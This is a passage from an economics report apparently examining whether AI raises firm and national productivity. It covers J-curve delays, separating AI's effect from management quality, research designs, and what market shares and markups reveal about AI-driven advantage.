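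Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later on, which is the rising part of the J-curve. This result holds only for plants that survived. If 100 plants adopt AI and the 20 that did worst close, the average rises even if none of the other 80 improves. So the study is good evidence that the early losses are real, and somewhat weaker evidence that a typical adopter will recover them. It also covers a different technology from the one most firms are adopting now.

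For generative AI, the nearest equivalent is a survey of 734 financial executives in late 2025. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked them how much AI had changed their firm's revenue, employment and output per worker. The researchers subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue and got an implied labour productivity gain of 0.6% for 2025. When asked directly, the executives put the gain in output per worker at about 1.7% in small firms and 2.1% in large ones.

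The researchers think the difference reflects a delay between staff doing tasks faster and the firm earning more from it. As evidence, they note that the gains executives perceived for 2025 closely match the implied gains the same executives expected for 2026, which average 1.8%. But executives who feel that AI is helping will tend to expect revenue to follow, and the researchers themselves mention optimism as a possible problem. Revenue would also stay low without any delay if firms are passing savings on to customers.

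The figures are also less precise than they look. Executives chose from a list of ranges, and the researchers counted "1 to 5%" as 3% and "little to no change" as zero. The average gain would be 0.6% if one firm in five chose "1 to 5%" and the rest chose "little to no change." The results held up under other ways of converting the answers, but a true average of 0.3% or 1% would not be surprising.

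Large gains for individual workers can also add up to only a small gain for a firm. Fortune (2026) cites a London School of Economics study in which employees who use AI may save up to a full working day a week. A worker who does five days' work in four produces 25% more per day. If one employee in ten did this and filled the spare day with equally useful work, the firm's output per worker would rise by 2.5%. If those employees spent half of the spare day checking the AI's output or learning to use its next version, the gain would be 1.25%.

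### US productivity in 2026 and AI's share of it

Recent national productivity figures look good but vary a lot. This table shows quarterly growth in output per hour outside farming, at an annual rate.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | |

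The revision to the 2025 figure comes from a summary by the exchange operator CME Group, and the fourth-quarter figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the latest number and reports growth of only 0.3% in manufacturing. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the rise was a lower 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

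The 3.6% estimate of productivity growth will probably rise. When BLS published it, the estimate of economic growth for the quarter was 3.4%, but statisticians raised that to 4.3% on 25 November (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If hours worked stay the same and the extra output came from businesses, productivity growth would be about one point higher.

To find out how much AI contributes to labour productivity growth, economists first separate that growth into its sources. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), from the San Francisco Fed, does this for the business sector.

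| Average growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| of which TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| of which everything else | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

"Everything else" is the effect of more equipment per hour worked (capital deepening), harder use of equipment and staff, and a more skilled workforce. More equipment and harder use explain 1.3 of the 1.8 points since 2023. During the computer boom of 1996–2004, output per hour grew 1.8 points a year faster than in the slow years that followed, and TFP accounted for 1.5 of those points. The current pickup is one point a year, and TFP accounts for only 0.2 of it. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* interprets a similar pattern as better tools for workers rather than a broad advance.

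Li also compared industries, as Stiroh had done. AI adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education, but of these, only professional services contributed noticeably more to productivity growth in 2024–25 than in 2006–19. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board agree that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. They argue that the pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. The timing supports their argument, since growth picked up in early 2023, when hardly any firms had done more than try out a chatbot.

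The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li, who measures how much each sector adds to national growth compared with 2006–19, because a small sector can speed up a good deal without adding much. The information sector also produces AI, software and cloud services, so its growth could partly reflect booming sales of AI to other sectors. Stiroh could count both the makers and the users of IT in his explanation of the 1990s, but only the users matter when measuring the advantage gained from using AI.

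Li's method counts a data centre as capital input from the time of the investment and credits it with a normal return, whether or not it is yet doing anything useful. If tens of billions of dollars' worth of new equipment is waiting for customers, measured TFP will be too low until they arrive. Unrecorded work on reorganisation lowers measured TFP in the same way. TFP growth of 0.7% would therefore be expected if AI did very little, but it could also occur if AI did a lot and firms were in the middle of a large J-curve. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, takes the second possibility seriously enough to expect productivity gains "in the future", though he gave no timeline (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

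Forecasts vary too widely to settle the matter. An earlier version of the executive survey by Baslandze and colleagues summarises two. Acemoglu predicts that AI will add at most 0.66% to TFP in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a similar method and get between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. When they reason from earlier technologies instead, they get 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

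### Where AI differs from computers

AI has spread faster than personal computers did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The comparable figure for personal computers three years after the IBM PC came out was about 20%. Much of the difference is because anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT from the first day, while a PC cost several weeks' wages. So the early part of the delay, when there is too little of the technology to affect productivity, should be shorter for AI.

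AI capability is also getting cheaper faster than computers did. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, which would cut the cost of a given result by two thirds. Quality-adjusted computer prices fell by about 30% a year at their fastest, in the late 1990s. But the hardware that AI runs on has become more expensive. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for years. In the 1990s, ordinary firms bought so much hardware because its price was falling.

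Ordinary firms now mostly rent AI, while a few technology companies invest heavily in data centres. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that capital deepening explains only about 15% of the expected AI gains at the firms they surveyed. In the 1990s it explained around half of the productivity gains from IT, and TFP explained the rest. Subscriptions, services and training make up about 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. Renting should shorten the delay for users, who don't have to wait for old factories to wear out. It also lets a firm drop AI as easily as it adopted it.

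Firms still need to reorganise, and in this respect AI seems to resemble earlier technologies. Half of the small firms in the survey expected to spend $12,500 or less on AI in 2026, or about $357 per employee for a typical firm. Firms cite an untrained workforce as one of the main reasons for not investing. A company can buy a chatbot licence in an afternoon, but it may need a year to choose which decisions to hand over to a machine, change the contracts and retrain the people who used to make those decisions. Unlike the electric motor, AI can do part of the reorganising itself, for instance by rewriting old software, but nobody has yet measured how much time that saves.

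The comparison is also weak because the starting date is a matter of choice. The San Francisco Fed's timeline traces AI back through the 1990s to the 1930s. The gains look overdue when counting from the first neural networks, but not when counting from ChatGPT, because electricity took 40 years and AI has had four. No evidence can disprove the argument if it allows a delay of any length.

### Reading an absence of measured gains

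When a regulator finds no gain in the national statistics, the first thing to know is how large a gain those statistics could have shown. Suppose TFP growth varies from year to year around its average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that the old average is known exactly. After n years, the average growth rate has a standard error of 1/√n points. To detect a lasting rise of g points a year at two standard errors takes

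n = (2 / g)²

| Forecast | Rise per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel, from earlier technologies, high | 1.3 points | 2 to 3 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from earlier technologies, low | 0.8 points | 6 to 7 |
| Acemoglu, upper limit | 0.066 points | about 900 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) has not clearly jumped after nearly four years of generative AI. This is some evidence against the highest forecasts, or at least against the idea that such large gains began immediately, but it is not evidence against the lowest forecasts.

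National productivity figures are also of almost no use to a regulator trying to measure concentration. If firms that produce 2% of business output became 20% more efficient through AI, national productivity would rise by 0.4%. Spread over two years, that would be 0.2 points a year, well within ordinary variation. A few firms could therefore gain a lead large enough to alarm competition authorities without moving the national figures, as Walmart nearly did in 1987.

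Company data are more informative, but how soon depends on the firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the full effect of computers took five to seven years to appear. The earliest customers in the ChatGPT Enterprise records started in January 2024, so if AI follows the same schedule, their gains should be visible between 2029 and 2031, or sooner if AI moves faster. A regulator who sees no gain in such a firm in 2026 has learned little about whether one is coming. A firm that uses AI without changing how it works, for example to draft routine letters, should see any gain quickly because it has no changes to complete first. If no gain appears, the AI probably isn't worth much to the firm.

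The regulator also needs to know whether a firm is still reorganising and has no lead yet, or already has a lead that the statistics have missed. Physical quantities can help distinguish the two. If the law firm reported contracts reviewed per hour as well as revenue, its gain would be visible in the first year. Insurance claims settled per employee or software releases per engineer could serve the same purpose in other sectors. If quantities per hour rise and revenue does not, the gain is real and is going to customers or to the AI supplier. If neither rises and a tenth of the staff are working on redesign, the firm is probably in the dip. If neither rises and nobody is working on redesign, the simplest explanation is that the firm has gained nothing.

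A regulator who attributes a lack of measured gains to this delay should therefore write down in advance which of these numbers should change, at which firms and by what year. If they haven't changed by then, the regulator should lower the estimate of how much AI is helping those firms, even if electricity took longer to raise measured productivity.

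## Separating the effect of AI from management quality

Suppose output per worker at a firm rises by the date a regulator wrote down. AI may have caused the rise, or good managers may have bought AI and made other improvements in the same year. To separate these explanations, researchers need a measure of management that does not simply reflect the firm's performance.

### How researchers score management

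The best-known measure of management quality is the World Management Survey, which Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen started in the 2000s. Interviewers telephone plant managers, ask open questions about how they run the plant, and score 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The managers do not know they are being scored, and the interviewers do not know the firm's results. According to the survey's *Original Papers*, a list of the project's research, firms with higher scores are more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Poor management is more common where competition is weak, and in family firms that pass control to the eldest son.

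Interviews are expensive, so statistical agencies use questionnaires instead. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, describe the one they developed with the US Census Bureau. It has 16 questions about monitoring, targets and incentives, such as how often the plant tracks performance indicators (from "never" to "hourly or more frequently") and whether managers win promotion through performance or through things like family connections. Each answer counts for between 0 and 1, and the plant's score is the average. The bureau surveyed about 35,000 plants for 2010 and again for 2015. The average score was 0.615, and 27% of plants scored below 0.5.

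The UK's Office for National Statistics runs a similar survey of firms every three years, covering continuous improvement, key performance indicators (the figures a firm tracks to judge its work), targets and employment practices. Only 27% of UK firms replied in 2023, compared with about three quarters of US plants, which replied because the law required it.

These scores measure how structured management is, not whether managers decide well, so a plant can score highly for setting detailed targets for a product that nobody wants. Bloom and colleagues also estimated that about 45% of the variation in scores is measurement error, close to what the telephone survey had found. They compared the answers from about 500 plants where two different people filled in the form because, in 2010, the Census Bureau mistakenly sent reminders to plants that had already replied.

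This noise weakens the most obvious remedy, comparing AI users with non-users that have the same management score. Suppose that AI does nothing, but that users are better managed and therefore 6% more productive. If half the variation in scores is noise, comparing firms with equal scores removes only about half of that lead, and the remaining 3% looks like an effect of AI.

### How much of the productivity gap management accounts for

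Bloom and colleagues calculated how much of the gap in labour productivity between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles is associated with each of four factors. For each factor, they multiplied its effect by the difference between its 90th and 10th percentiles, then divided by the productivity gap. The last column below shows the same calculation using their estimates from a single equation with all four factors.

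| Factor | Share of the gap, counted alone | Share, counted together |
|---|---|---|
| Management score | 21.6% | about 15% |
| Research spending | 21.6% | about 15% |
| Computers, software and communications | 12.0% | about 9% |
| Staff with a college degree | 15.9% | about 4% |
| Sum | 71.1% | 44.1% |

The separate shares add up to far more than the joint share because well-managed firms also do more research and hire more graduates. Researchers attribute this overlap to whichever factor they count first, so "management explains 22% of the gap" and "management explains 15%" are both fair descriptions of the same data.

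The estimated effect of management also depends heavily on what the estimate controls for. In the raw data, a plant one standard deviation above the average management score has 26% higher output per worker. Among plants in the same industry with similar equipment, materials, size and education, the difference is 3.7%. Comparing changes within the same plants from 2010 to 2015 reduces it to about 1.4%. Noise probably explains part of that last drop, since it hides small changes within a plant more than large differences between plants. The estimated effect of equipment fell by almost nine tenths in the same comparison, although equipment surely still mattered. A study that follows firms over time could underestimate AI's effect for the same reason.

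### Why the lead has no single division

The overlap in the table would exist even if each factor did its work independently. Complementarity adds a problem that perfect data would not solve, as in the earlier example of a 9-point lead. Let M be 1 for a well-managed firm and 0 for an ordinary one, let A be 1 for a firm with AI and 0 for one without, and suppose that

log productivity = 0.10M + 0.05A + 0.10MA

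| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary management | 0 | 0.05 |
| Good management | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A firm with both AI and good management leads a firm with neither by 0.25 log points, or about 28%. If we add AI first, while management is still ordinary, AI contributes 0.05 and management 0.20. If we add AI last, it contributes 0.15 and management 0.10. The average over both orders, which economists call the Shapley value, attributes 0.10 to AI and 0.15 to management.

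If the leader lost its AI, it would fall by 0.15, or about 14%, which is its AI-driven advantage over a rival that has none. If an ordinary rival bought the same AI, it would gain only 0.05, so a subsidy for AI would leave four fifths of the gap in place. The average of the two, 0.10, is useful for dividing credit, but no actual change to either firm would produce it.

If the rival also buys the AI, the leader is ahead by 0.20. None of that gap is AI-driven advantage, because both firms have the same AI. But if neither firm had AI, the leader would be ahead by only 0.10. AI has doubled the gap, so management training for the rival would be worth twice as much as before.

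Complementarity also makes studies hard to compare. If AI use is equally common among well-managed and ordinary firms, an equation without the MA term gives the average effect of AI across the industry. That average is 0.07 if a fifth of firms are well managed and 0.13 if four fifths are, so two careful studies of the same software could differ by nearly a factor of two.

Estimating the MA term requires many firms of all four kinds. If half of 1,000 firms are well managed, and 15% of those and 5% of the others use AI, only 25 firms have AI and ordinary management. If the logarithm of productivity has a standard deviation of 0.4, as it roughly does for TFP among US plants, the standard error on the MA term is about 0.10, as large as the term. The sample would need about 3,700 firms for the term to be two standard errors from zero. With management scores as noisy as the American ones, the measured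 term would shrink by half, and the sample would need about 15,000 firms.

### American multinationals and information technology

The best evidence that management and technology raise each other's returns comes from the computer boom. After 1995, productivity in industries that used IT heavily grew much faster in the US than in Europe, although IT cost about the same everywhere. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) studied US-owned businesses in Europe to test whether the difference came from operating in the US or from American firms themselves.

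Their model is a more detailed version of the MA equation, with the amount of IT in place of a yes or no. In simplified form,

log output per worker = (a + s × O) × log IT per worker + other inputs

where O is the quality of management. The term in brackets is the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more IT per worker. If s is above zero, that return is higher at better-managed firms.

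"Americans Do IT Better" uses data on more than 11,000 UK establishments between 1995 and 2003. It has no management scores for them, so it compares them by owner. Establishments owned by US multinationals got more output from their IT than those owned by other multinationals, particularly in the industries behind the US productivity boom. They did not get more from their other inputs, which makes it less likely that they were simply better at everything or charged higher prices across the board.

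The researchers also looked at takeovers, because American firms might have bought British businesses that already used IT well. Before the takeovers, the return on IT was no different at establishments that US firms would later buy than at those that other firms would buy. Afterwards, it was higher at the establishments US firms had bought.

For seven European countries, the researchers did have management scores. They used the scores for hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, on which US firms did better. Once they allowed the return on IT to vary with these scores, American ownership no longer made a significant difference to that return. These management practices accounted for most of the American advantage in using IT.

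The takeover test would be harder to interpret for AI. It works because the new owner changes the management while the technology available to the firm stays the same. An American company that buys a British insurer today might also bring a model trained on its own claims records. If the return on AI then rose, a researcher could not tell whether better management or better AI had raised it.

### Which British firms took up AI

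The most direct evidence on management and AI is about adoption. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) links UK firms' 2020 management scores to their 2023 answers about technology. Of the 7,525 firms that answered, 8.6% used AI in their processes or methods, 9.2% had only tested it, and 18.5% considered it applicable but had not tried it. Half said it was not applicable, and the rest did not know.

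The main analysis compares AI users only with firms that considered AI applicable but had not tried it. It covers 1,292 firms with complete records, about a third of which used AI. Among firms of similar size, industry, age, region and 2020 labour productivity, those with a 2020 management score 0.1 higher were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023. Among 881 firms that had not adopted AI, those with a score 0.1 higher were 1.4 points more likely to plan to adopt it in 2024. When the researchers instead matched firms in the top half of the scores with similar firms in the bottom half, the better-managed firms were 5 to 10 points more likely to use AI, depending on the matching method.

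The relationship is statistically clear but weak. Users had scored 0.610 on average and non-users 0.586, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The whole equation explains only about 2% of the variation in AI use, so a firm's score does little to predict whether it uses AI.

Even so, a small difference in management could mislead a study of AI's effect on productivity. The US estimates, corrected for noise, suggest that plants scoring 0.024 higher on management have about 1% higher output per worker when inputs are similar, or nearly 3% when inputs vary. This conversion is rough because the UK questions differ and the UK scores are for firms, not plants. But executives in the US survey by Baslandze and colleagues put the productivity gain from AI in 2025 at around 2%, so the bias could be as large as the effect.

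Monitoring practices predicted AI use best. Among the four parts of the score, KPIs had the largest estimate. A KPI score 0.1 higher was associated with AI use 2.2 points higher. The estimate for targets was the most precise, at 1.7 points for the same increase. The estimates for continuous improvement and employment practices were smaller and could easily be due to chance. Coyle and colleagues suggest that firms that already measure their work can judge whether an AI tool is helping, and that shared figures help departments coordinate. They also mention that firms that watch their staff closely may want AI for more surveillance.

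Firms that track many indicators might simply have more data, which AI needs, so the researchers added a measure of how many kinds of data analysis each firm used. The estimates for targets and KPIs both fell to 1.4 points. The decline for targets was slight and the estimate remained significant, but the estimate for KPIs was no longer significant. The researchers conclude that their results hold, though the evidence is stronger for targets than for KPIs.

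AI use was also related to who makes decisions. Among 574 firms with several sites, those where only headquarters decided on new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Local teams may be better at finding uses for it, but firms with very different sites may also delegate more and have more reason to experiment.

None of this is evidence about AI's return, because the study records which firms adopted AI and not what they gained from it.

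### Does the comparison with other technologies rule out general quality?

Coyle and colleagues argue against the explanation that good firms are simply good at everything, including adopting AI. They ran the same analysis for four other technologies, reasoning that if general quality were the explanation, management scores should predict adoption of all of them. In the main analysis, the scores predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI, and did not predict robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment.

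But the result depends on excluding firms that answered "not applicable". The paper's appendix includes estimates that count those firms as non-users. The table shows both versions, with shares of users calculated from the survey's counts.

| Technology | Users, where applicable | Effect of a score 0.1 higher | Users, with "not applicable" counted | Effect of a score 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
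| AI | 32% | 2.6 points | 11% | 2.1 points |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 1.2 points | 84% | 3.0 points |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.1 points | 79% | 3.0 points |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.2 points | 55% | 1.6 points |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.2 points | 10% | 0.7 points |

Across all firms, better management is associated with more use of all five technologies, and the link is stronger for cloud computing and software than for AI. General quality would produce this pattern.

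The restriction drops firms that answered "not applicable" because some businesses, such as hairdressers, have no use for a technology like robots. Counting them as non-adopters would confuse the nature of the business with the quality of its management. But "not applicable" is also a manager's judgement. When the survey ran, a year after ChatGPT came out, half of the firms judged that AI had no application in their business, though most of them presumably wrote letters and kept accounts, which AI can help with. Better managers may be quicker to see a use, and if so, dropping these firms removes part of the effect of management. For specialised software, dropping the firms that answered "not applicable" removes almost the whole effect.

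The restriction also leaves little variation between firms in the use of mature technologies. If 93% of firms already use software, better management can add at most seven percentage points. Odds have no such cap, so they allow a fairer comparison. By a rough conversion of the main estimates, a management score 0.1 higher raises the odds of using AI by about 13% and the odds of using cloud computing by about 19%. When all firms are included, the figures are 23% for AI, 25% for cloud computing, 20% for software, and 7% to 8% for equipment and robotics.

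On this evidence, AI resembles other information technology in how much management matters to it, and management seems to matter less for physical machines. That fits what Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found for computers, but it does not support the claim that AI makes unique demands on management. Coyle and colleagues warn that AI was new in 2023 while the other technologies were established, so they may have measured what it takes to adopt any new and uncertain technology. A better test would compare AI today with cloud computing when only a tenth of firms used it.

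### Designs that could isolate AI's effect

A stronger test needs firms whose access to AI differs for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign firms to receive AI, management training, both or neither. This experiment would fill all four cells of the earlier table, and with 250 firms in each cell it could just detect an MA term of 0.10. Bloom and colleagues cite a precedent for the management half, a randomised trial in Indian factories in which better management practices raised productivity, profits and employment. Most evidence on AI, however, will have to come from cheaper designs, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail.

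Researchers can compare AI adopters with non-adopters that had the same management score and productivity growth before adoption, but they have to assume that the two groups would have continued to grow alike without AI. This assumption fails if a new chief executive buys AI, replaces weak managers and drops unprofitable products in the same year, because the earlier data don't capture those changes. It also fails if firms adopt AI after a bad year. A firm whose productivity fell 5% because it lost one large customer will probably recover anyway, and the recovery will look like the effect of AI. Matching firms on several earlier years of data helps with the second problem but not the first.

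In a staggered rollout, a company introduces AI at some sites earlier than at others, for example in January and June. The sites still waiting can serve as the comparison group because they share the same strategy, brand and head office. This comparison is valid only if the order of the rollout is unrelated to how the sites would have developed without AI, but companies often start with the sites whose managers are keenest to use it. A company-wide management score would not reveal differences between sites, and Bloom and colleagues found that about 40% of the variation in management, after removing noise, is between plants of the same firm. Researchers should therefore score each site's management before the rollout starts.

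The calculation can also go wrong when gains build up over time. Suppose AI raises a site's productivity by 2% in its first year of use and 6% in its second. One group of sites starts using AI in 2025 and another in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the late group gains 2 points and the early group gains 4. A standard regression partly uses the early sites as a comparison for the late ones, and that comparison would give an effect of −2 points, although AI helped both groups. Comparing new adopters only with sites that do not yet have AI avoids the problem.

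The best-known study of this kind, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed the rollout of an AI assistant among about 5,000 customer-support agents. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and less experienced agents gained the most. The agents all worked for one company, so the study measures AI's effect under that company's management. In the earlier example, such a study would find 0.05 or 0.15 depending on which firm took part. The assistant narrowed the gap between workers, and people often cite this as evidence that AI narrows gaps, but the study doesn't show whether the company pulled away from its competitors.

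**Unexpected loss or gain of access.** When an outside event suddenly cuts off AI, firms have no time to choose how to respond. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for most of April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block increased. The forced withdrawal of two advanced models in June 2026 may offer another test.

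This method assumes that nothing else changed at the same time and that users really lost their AI, but the Italian programmers regained access within days. A short outage also measures the disruption of losing AI rather than the advantage of having it. Firms can postpone work until the service returns, which makes the loss look small, or they may have forgotten how to work without AI, which makes it look large. Quarterly accounts are too coarse, since a 14% drop for three weeks lowers a quarter's output by only about 3%. Researchers would need daily or weekly counts of physical output.

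If researchers had scored management before an outage, they could still see whether well-managed firms lost more from it, which most designs cannot show. In the earlier example, those firms would lose 0.15 and the others 0.05, and the difference is the MA term. Sudden gains of access can serve the same purpose. An AI supplier with a waiting list could admit customers by lottery at almost no cost, although the result would apply only to firms keen enough to join the list.

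**Instruments.** An instrument changes firms' use of AI and affects productivity only through that change. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) suggests firms' experience of remote work as a candidate. During the pandemic, firms had to offer remote jobs if their own jobs could be done remotely and other local employers could offer remote work. Schubert predicted each firm's remote hiring from the combination of these two conditions, measured in 2019, while controlling for each separately. In US job advertisements, 10 percentage points more remote hiring in 2021–22 raised the share mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points in the year to September 2024, a large effect given that the average firm's share was around 0.1%. Between occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points.

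The design holds up fairly well for that question. Predicted remote hiring was not associated with earlier growth, from 2017 to 2019, in demand for AI skills or advanced degrees, although it would have been if it merely identified technology-minded firms. A second instrument, based on commuting times, also gave positive and significant estimates. Excluding technology companies halved the effect between firms but barely changed the effect within firms.

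However, the same instrument would not reveal AI's effect on productivity unless remote work affected productivity only through AI. Schubert finds that remote work also led firms to hire more people with managerial and decision-making skills, so the instrument changes management, which a researcher wants to hold constant. Even a small effect through management matters, because an instrumental estimate divides the instrument's effect on productivity by its effect on AI use. Suppose an instrument raises productivity by 0.6% and AI use by 4 percentage points. The implied gain from adopting AI is 0.6% / 0.04, or 15%. If half of the 0.6% came from the change in management, the true gain would be 7.5%.

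Instruments for management would also help. Bloom and colleagues found that after a very large new plant opened in a US county, existing plants there improved their management relative to plants in the runner-up county for the investment. The improvement came only where managers often moved between the existing plant's industry and the new plant's. If a new plant improved its neighbours' management without changing their use of AI, researchers could measure how much more the neighbours gained from the AI they already had. But managers who change jobs today would probably also bring knowledge of AI, which could change how the neighbours use it.

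### Reverse causation and AI that changes management

The executive surveys by Yotzov and colleagues suggest that productivity can also lead to AI use instead of resulting from it. Problems at a firm can lead to AI use as well. In Schubert's data, remote work raised demand for AI skills much more at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert interprets this as a sign that they were automating work that had gone badly when done remotely. A simple comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't overstates its effect if successful firms adopt it early and understates it if struggling firms do, so the direction of the error can differ between industries.

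Using a management score from 2020 to predict AI use in 2023 does not fully rule out the possibility that AI produced the good management. The survey first included technology questions in 2023, according to *More than Just Plug & Play* (2026), the same UK researchers' slides for a September conference. Nobody knows which of the 2023 users already had AI in 2020, so AI may have shaped some of the earlier scores. This was probably rare, because few firms used AI then. It will matter much more for studies that start from 2023 scores.

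AI use and management quality now appear to change together. When Coyle and colleagues used management scores from 2023 instead of 2020, continuous improvement went from a weak predictor of AI use to the strongest of the score's four parts. They suggest that AI may have improved these practices. The 2023 analysis also covers nearly three times as many firms, so the change in sample could explain part of the difference. AI can also worsen management. McElheran and colleagues found that some older factories gave up structured practices after adopting it.

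Some of the change in management scores may not reflect any change in how plants are run. A plant that buys an AI dashboard can truthfully answer that it now tracks its indicators "hourly or more frequently", which earns the top mark, even if its managers never look at the dashboard. Answers about what managers did in response to the figures would be harder to inflate.

If AI improves management, researchers should not control for a firm's current management score. Suppose M in the earlier equation is a score between 0 and 1, and AI raises a firm's score from 0.5 to 0.7. Its log productivity rises from 0.05 to 0.19, a gain of 0.14. A researcher who compares the firm with a non-user that scores 0.7 today finds a lead of only 0.12, because the comparison leaves out the 0.02 gained through better management. Controlling for the score from before adoption avoids this.

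The missing 0.02 is part of the firm's AI-driven advantage only if the firm would lose it along with the AI. The firm would lose 0.12 if managers kept their new habits, and the full 0.14 if the habits existed only because the software enforced them. The UK survey could provide some evidence on whether AI changes management. If it keeps to its three-year cycle, the 2026 wave will provide the first repeat measurements of both AI use and management for the same firms, and researchers could see whether management scores rose after adoption or had already been rising.

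## Market shares, markups and concentration across sectors

Competition authorities seldom have management scores or productivity figures for the firms they watch, but they can usually find out how much each firm sells. Market share often won't reveal an advantage from AI, because a firm can be much more efficient than its rivals and only slightly larger. It might still reveal some advantages that are missing from productivity data, since a firm with a lasting lead from AI should take customers from its rivals.

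### How a lead in efficiency becomes a lead in sales

Besides the HHI, economists use the sales share of an industry's largest firm and the combined share of its four largest. The four-firm share does not reflect how sales are split among those four. Suppose four firms have 15% each in one industry, while in another the largest firm has 57% and the next three have 1% each. If every other firm in both industries has 1%, the four-firm share is 60% in both, but the HHI is 940 in the first and 3,292 in the second.

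Now take an industry of five equal firms, which has an HHI of 2,000. AI makes one of them 10% more efficient, and it lowers its price to match. Its sales then grow by a factor of

1.1^(e − 1)

where e is the percentage by which its volume rises when it cuts its price by 1%. If e is 4, its sales grow by a third, its market share goes from 20% to 25%, and the HHI rises to 2,031. If e is only 1.5, because customers are loyal or have long contracts, its share reaches 20.8% and the HHI rises by less than one point. For comparison, the US merger guidelines of 2023 presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points to a highly concentrated market. Even with e at 4, the firm would need an efficiency lead of about 18% to add 100 points by itself.

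A firm that becomes more efficient can keep its old price and take the whole gain as profit, which leaves market shares unchanged. A firm can also gain share without becoming more efficient, for example by buying a rival.

The result also depends on how the market is defined. Suppose ten towns of equal size have one grocer each, and a national chain opens a shop in every town and takes half the sales in each. The national HHI rises from 1,000 to 2,750, while the HHI in each town falls from 10,000 to 5,000. The national figures would suggest less competition, even though shoppers in each town now have two grocers to choose from instead of one.

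### Markups

When a firm keeps its gain as profit, the gain should appear in its markup, the ratio of its price to its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Accounts don't record marginal cost, so economists usually infer the markup from a condition that holds for any firm that minimises its costs:

markup = h × sales / spending on a variable input

Here h is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of that input. A firm that has an h of 0.85, sells $100 million of output and spends $60 million on the input has a markup of 1.42, so its price is 42% above marginal cost.

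In 2020, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger applied this method to listed US companies. They used the cost of goods sold, an accounting item for the direct costs of production, as the variable input. The average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Nearly all of the rise came from companies whose markups were already high, and the typical company's markup hardly changed.

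Critics have questioned both parts of the formula. James Traina pointed out that companies now spend relatively more on selling and administration, which the cost of goods sold leaves out. If the company above also spends $25 million on these, and h for the broader set of costs is 0.95, its markup is only 1.12. When Traina counted such costs as variable, most of the rise in markups disappeared. Steve Bond and colleagues objected to how h is estimated. They showed that when researchers have data on sales but not on quantities, and so estimate how revenue rather than output responds to the input, the formula gives no information about the markup. The level of markups and the size of their rise are therefore very uncertain, though other evidence also suggests that sales have moved towards high-markup firms.

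Traina's objection matters more for AI than it did for earlier technology. If the company replaces $10 million of support staff, whose wages it included in the cost of goods sold, with a $10 million AI service that it records under administration, its measured markup rises from 1.42 to 1.70, although its prices, output and total costs haven't changed. Researchers who use markups to look for AI-driven advantage therefore need to check whether total costs fell along with the cost of goods sold.

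### Dominant firms before generative AI

Concentration was rising long before firms could have gained much from AI. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, used the US Economic Census to follow 676 industries from 1982 to 2012, in sectors that make up about 80% of employment and output. On average, sales concentration rose by every measure they used. Employment concentration rose more slowly, so leading firms were winning large market shares with relatively few workers.

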